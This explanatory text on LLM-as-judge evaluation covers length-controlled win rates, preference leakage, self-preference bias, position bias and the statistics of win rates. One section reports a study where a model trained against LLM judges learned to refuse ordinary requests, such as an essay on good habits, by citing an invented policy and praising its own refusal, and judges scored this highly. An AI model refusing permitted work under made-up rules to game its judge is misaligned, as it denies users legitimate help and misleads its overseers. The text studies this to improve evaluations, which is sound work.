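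### How a length-controlled win rate works

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which also acts as the judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers from 22.9% to 64.3% just by telling it to be concise or detailed. Their length-controlled win rate estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. It starts from a formula for the judge's verdicts:

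P(win) = g(M + φ × tanh(D/s) + Q)

M is the difference in general quality between the two models. D is the difference in length on this instruction, s is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge. Tanh levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. Q adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction, and g(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the sum into a probability.

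Dubois and colleagues fit this formula to the judge's verdicts, set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all the instructions. Suppose M is 0.2, φ is 0.5, Q is zero, and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Its predicted chance of winning is g(0.58), or 64%, which falls to g(0.2), or 55%, when the length term is set to zero.

With this control, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The control can also reverse a ranking. A Mistral model that used best-of-16 gave answers almost twice as long as those of Claude 3 Opus. It led Opus by 34.9% to 29.0% on the raw win rate but trailed by 30.0% to 40.4% with the control. The control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98, although this improvement fell just short of statistical significance.

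### What the control can't correct

Extra length may be a real improvement. If a revised answer to a patient adds a warning about a drug interaction, controlling for length may remove some of the credit for that warning. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes the higher win rates of longer answers mainly to the information they add. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes the reader wants a comparison at equal length.

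The formula also needs the difference in length to vary between instructions. If a method lengthens every answer by about the same amount, the fit can't separate length from quality, because the two always occur together. To prevent cheating, Dubois and colleagues made the fit favour quality as the explanation in unclear cases. When they cut short GPT-4's weaker answers, its raw win rate was 3.7%, and its controlled win rate was 25.9% without this precaution and 12.2% with it. As a side effect, a method that pads every answer evenly may keep much of its undeserved lead.

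Researchers should therefore report the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average length. Gorbatovski and colleagues report both win rates, and one of their plain SFT models scored 6.7% with length control and 4.5% without it. Researchers could also give both methods the same word limit, provided it leaves room for everything the principles require.

### Judges and related models

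A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. This can distort a comparison if a model related to the judge wrote the training data for only one of the methods. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Mistral 7B on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash, then had each teacher judge the two students against each other. If each student has a win rate of 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the leakage score is 20%, because 60 is 20% above the average of 50.

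| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, for example) | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series | 2.8% |

The score was close to zero when the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so the problem doesn't affect every pair of models. It was larger on subjective questions, which resemble most alignment tests. It was also larger for students trained with SFT on a teacher's answers (23.6%) than for students trained with DPO on the teacher's preferences (5.2%). A judge related to the teacher could therefore make SFT look better than DPO when the two are equally good.

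Scoring each principle separately doesn't stop judges from favoring their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), judges checked answers against lists of yes-or-no criteria. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. Such errors were rare, and GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall. On HealthBench, a medical test with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points too high relative to a panel of five judges, after an adjustment for its general strictness. Majority votes from a panel reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

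Some apparent self-preference is only confusion about hard questions. A judge that got a problem wrong may also fail to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 54.1% chance of being better, only 20.0 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, a preference of 32.9% disappeared. Across all their tests, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained.

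Pombal and colleagues also checked the effect of difficulty by grouping the programming tasks by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio stayed above 7 in three of the four groups and fell to zero in the easiest one. Self-preference therefore seems real for some judges but smaller than simple measurements suggest. It varies too much for a standard correction, so using an unrelated judge is easier.

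### When a trained model fools a new judge

A judge that took no part in training can still share the training judge's weaknesses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to train smaller judges, then used those judges to train other models by reinforcement learning. One of the models trained with these judges, based on Llama 3.1 8B, learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on good habits. Its responses cited an invented policy against the request and then called the refusal correct.

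The smaller judge and gpt-oss-120b both gave these answers high scores. Liu and colleagues added warnings about the trick to the instructions for gpt-oss-120b, but it still failed to detect it. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. A second model, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, even with a statistical control for style.

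GPT-4.1 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would have been a better check. But reading a few of the answers would have revealed the problem.

### Setting up the judge

The judge should normally see only what the user will see, usually the final answer. A critique that ends by declaring the new answer compliant is a mild form of the self-praise that misled GPT-4.1. Final answers can contain similar claims, and the Reflect-Reasoning team suspected that its earlier judge favoured answers that listed each principle.

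The experimenter should also hide which method wrote each answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then score all the selections from 1 to 7. The models wrote no text, so style couldn't reveal which model had made a selection. Without labels, self-preference disappeared after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. The researchers then labelled selections of similar quality as the judge's own or another model's, sometimes falsely. Scores averaged about 4.9 with the "own" label and 4.5 with the other, whichever model had made the selection.

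Labels such as "baseline" and "revised answer" may have a similar effect, though this experiment didn't test them. Removing the labels may not be enough if one method always uses the same headings. Converting both answers to the same plain layout hides more than removing labels alone. When Li and colleagues rewrote answers to remove differences in style, one leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The experimenter then has to check that rewriting hasn't changed the content.

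The order of the answers affects some judges' verdicts. Norman and colleagues showed each judge every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 points of that, while Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time. Repeating the test wouldn't have revealed this bias, because Qwen gave almost the same verdicts each time. The usual remedy is to run both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

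Finally, people should judge a sample of the same pairs under the same conditions, as they did for Reflect-Reasoning. Agreement between the judge and people is easier to interpret after a correction for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In Norman and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons, but its κ was only 0.51. If both verdicts were equally common, correcting for chance would turn 84.9% into a κ of 0.70. The further drop to 0.51 probably comes from pairs that people called ties, which the percentage leaves out. People can also share a judge's bias. AlpacaEval's designers originally did not control for length because people in their data preferred longer answers too.

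### Rare violations and needless refusals

A win rate gives every comparison the same weight, so a few dangerous answers hardly affect it. In medicine, Bell and colleagues' trained 32-billion-parameter Olmo model won 86.3% of its comparisons against prompted revision, but it did not break principles significantly less often. Tulu was the only one of the five trained models that broke principles significantly less often than prompted revision.

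Measuring rare failures takes many answers. If the bank finds no leaks of customer data in n answers, the upper end of the 95% interval for the true rate is about 3/n. Finding no leaks in 500 answers is therefore compatible with a leak rate of 0.6%, or 6,000 leaks per million answers.

Evaluations should count refusals separately. Reflect-Reasoning refused about as often as the system-prompt baseline, but the share of refusals that gave no explanation or alternative fell from 18.1% to 7.5%. A judge may rightly prefer the fuller refusal, but that preference doesn't show whether the model should have refused. Testing on harmless requests, such as those in XSTest, does show this, and would probably have revealed immediately that Liu and colleagues' model refuses them.

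### How precise a win rate is

Suppose that a method wins 55% of 271 comparisons and there are no ties. The standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.55 × 0.45 / 271) = 3.0 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 49% to 61%. It includes 50%, so the two methods may be equally good. Excluding 50% takes about 380 comparisons at a 55% win rate and about 2,400 at 52%.

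Reflect-Reasoning had this result with Olmo-3-7B on the prompts where both systems revised, but Bell and colleagues counted each tie as half a win. Ties reduce the variation, so their interval is ±5.5 points instead of ±5.9. If t is the share of ties, p × (1 − p) in the formula becomes p × (1 − p) − t/4. Ties in about 14% of comparisons would explain the difference.

When each answer gets its own pass or fail mark, testing both methods on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that the supplier's model complies on 410 of 500 questions and the bank's old model on 400. If the bank treats these as separate samples, the 2-point difference has a margin of ±4.9 points. But suppose that the models differ on only 30 questions, of which the supplier's model passes 20 and the old model 10. The standard error of the paired difference is

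√(30 − (20 − 10)²/500) / 500 = 1.1 points

and the margin shrinks to ±2.1 points. The lead still isn't quite significant, but the estimate is more than twice as precise.

These intervals leave out the variation between training runs. If the prompts contribute a standard error of 3.0 points and runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, a result from one run has a standard error of √(3.0² + 2²) = 3.6 points. Using more prompts reduces only the 3.0 points contributed by the prompts.

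A study with many comparisons also needs a correction such as Holm's, which Mirzaei used. With 20 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one result below the usual 0.05 threshold is 64%. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too large. Soumik applied it to 20 tests of ways to make judges agree better with people. Five had p-values below 0.05, but only three passed the correction. The fourth, a 4.7-point gain from swapping the order of answers, had a p-value of 0.004, which was above its limit of 0.05/17, or 0.0029.
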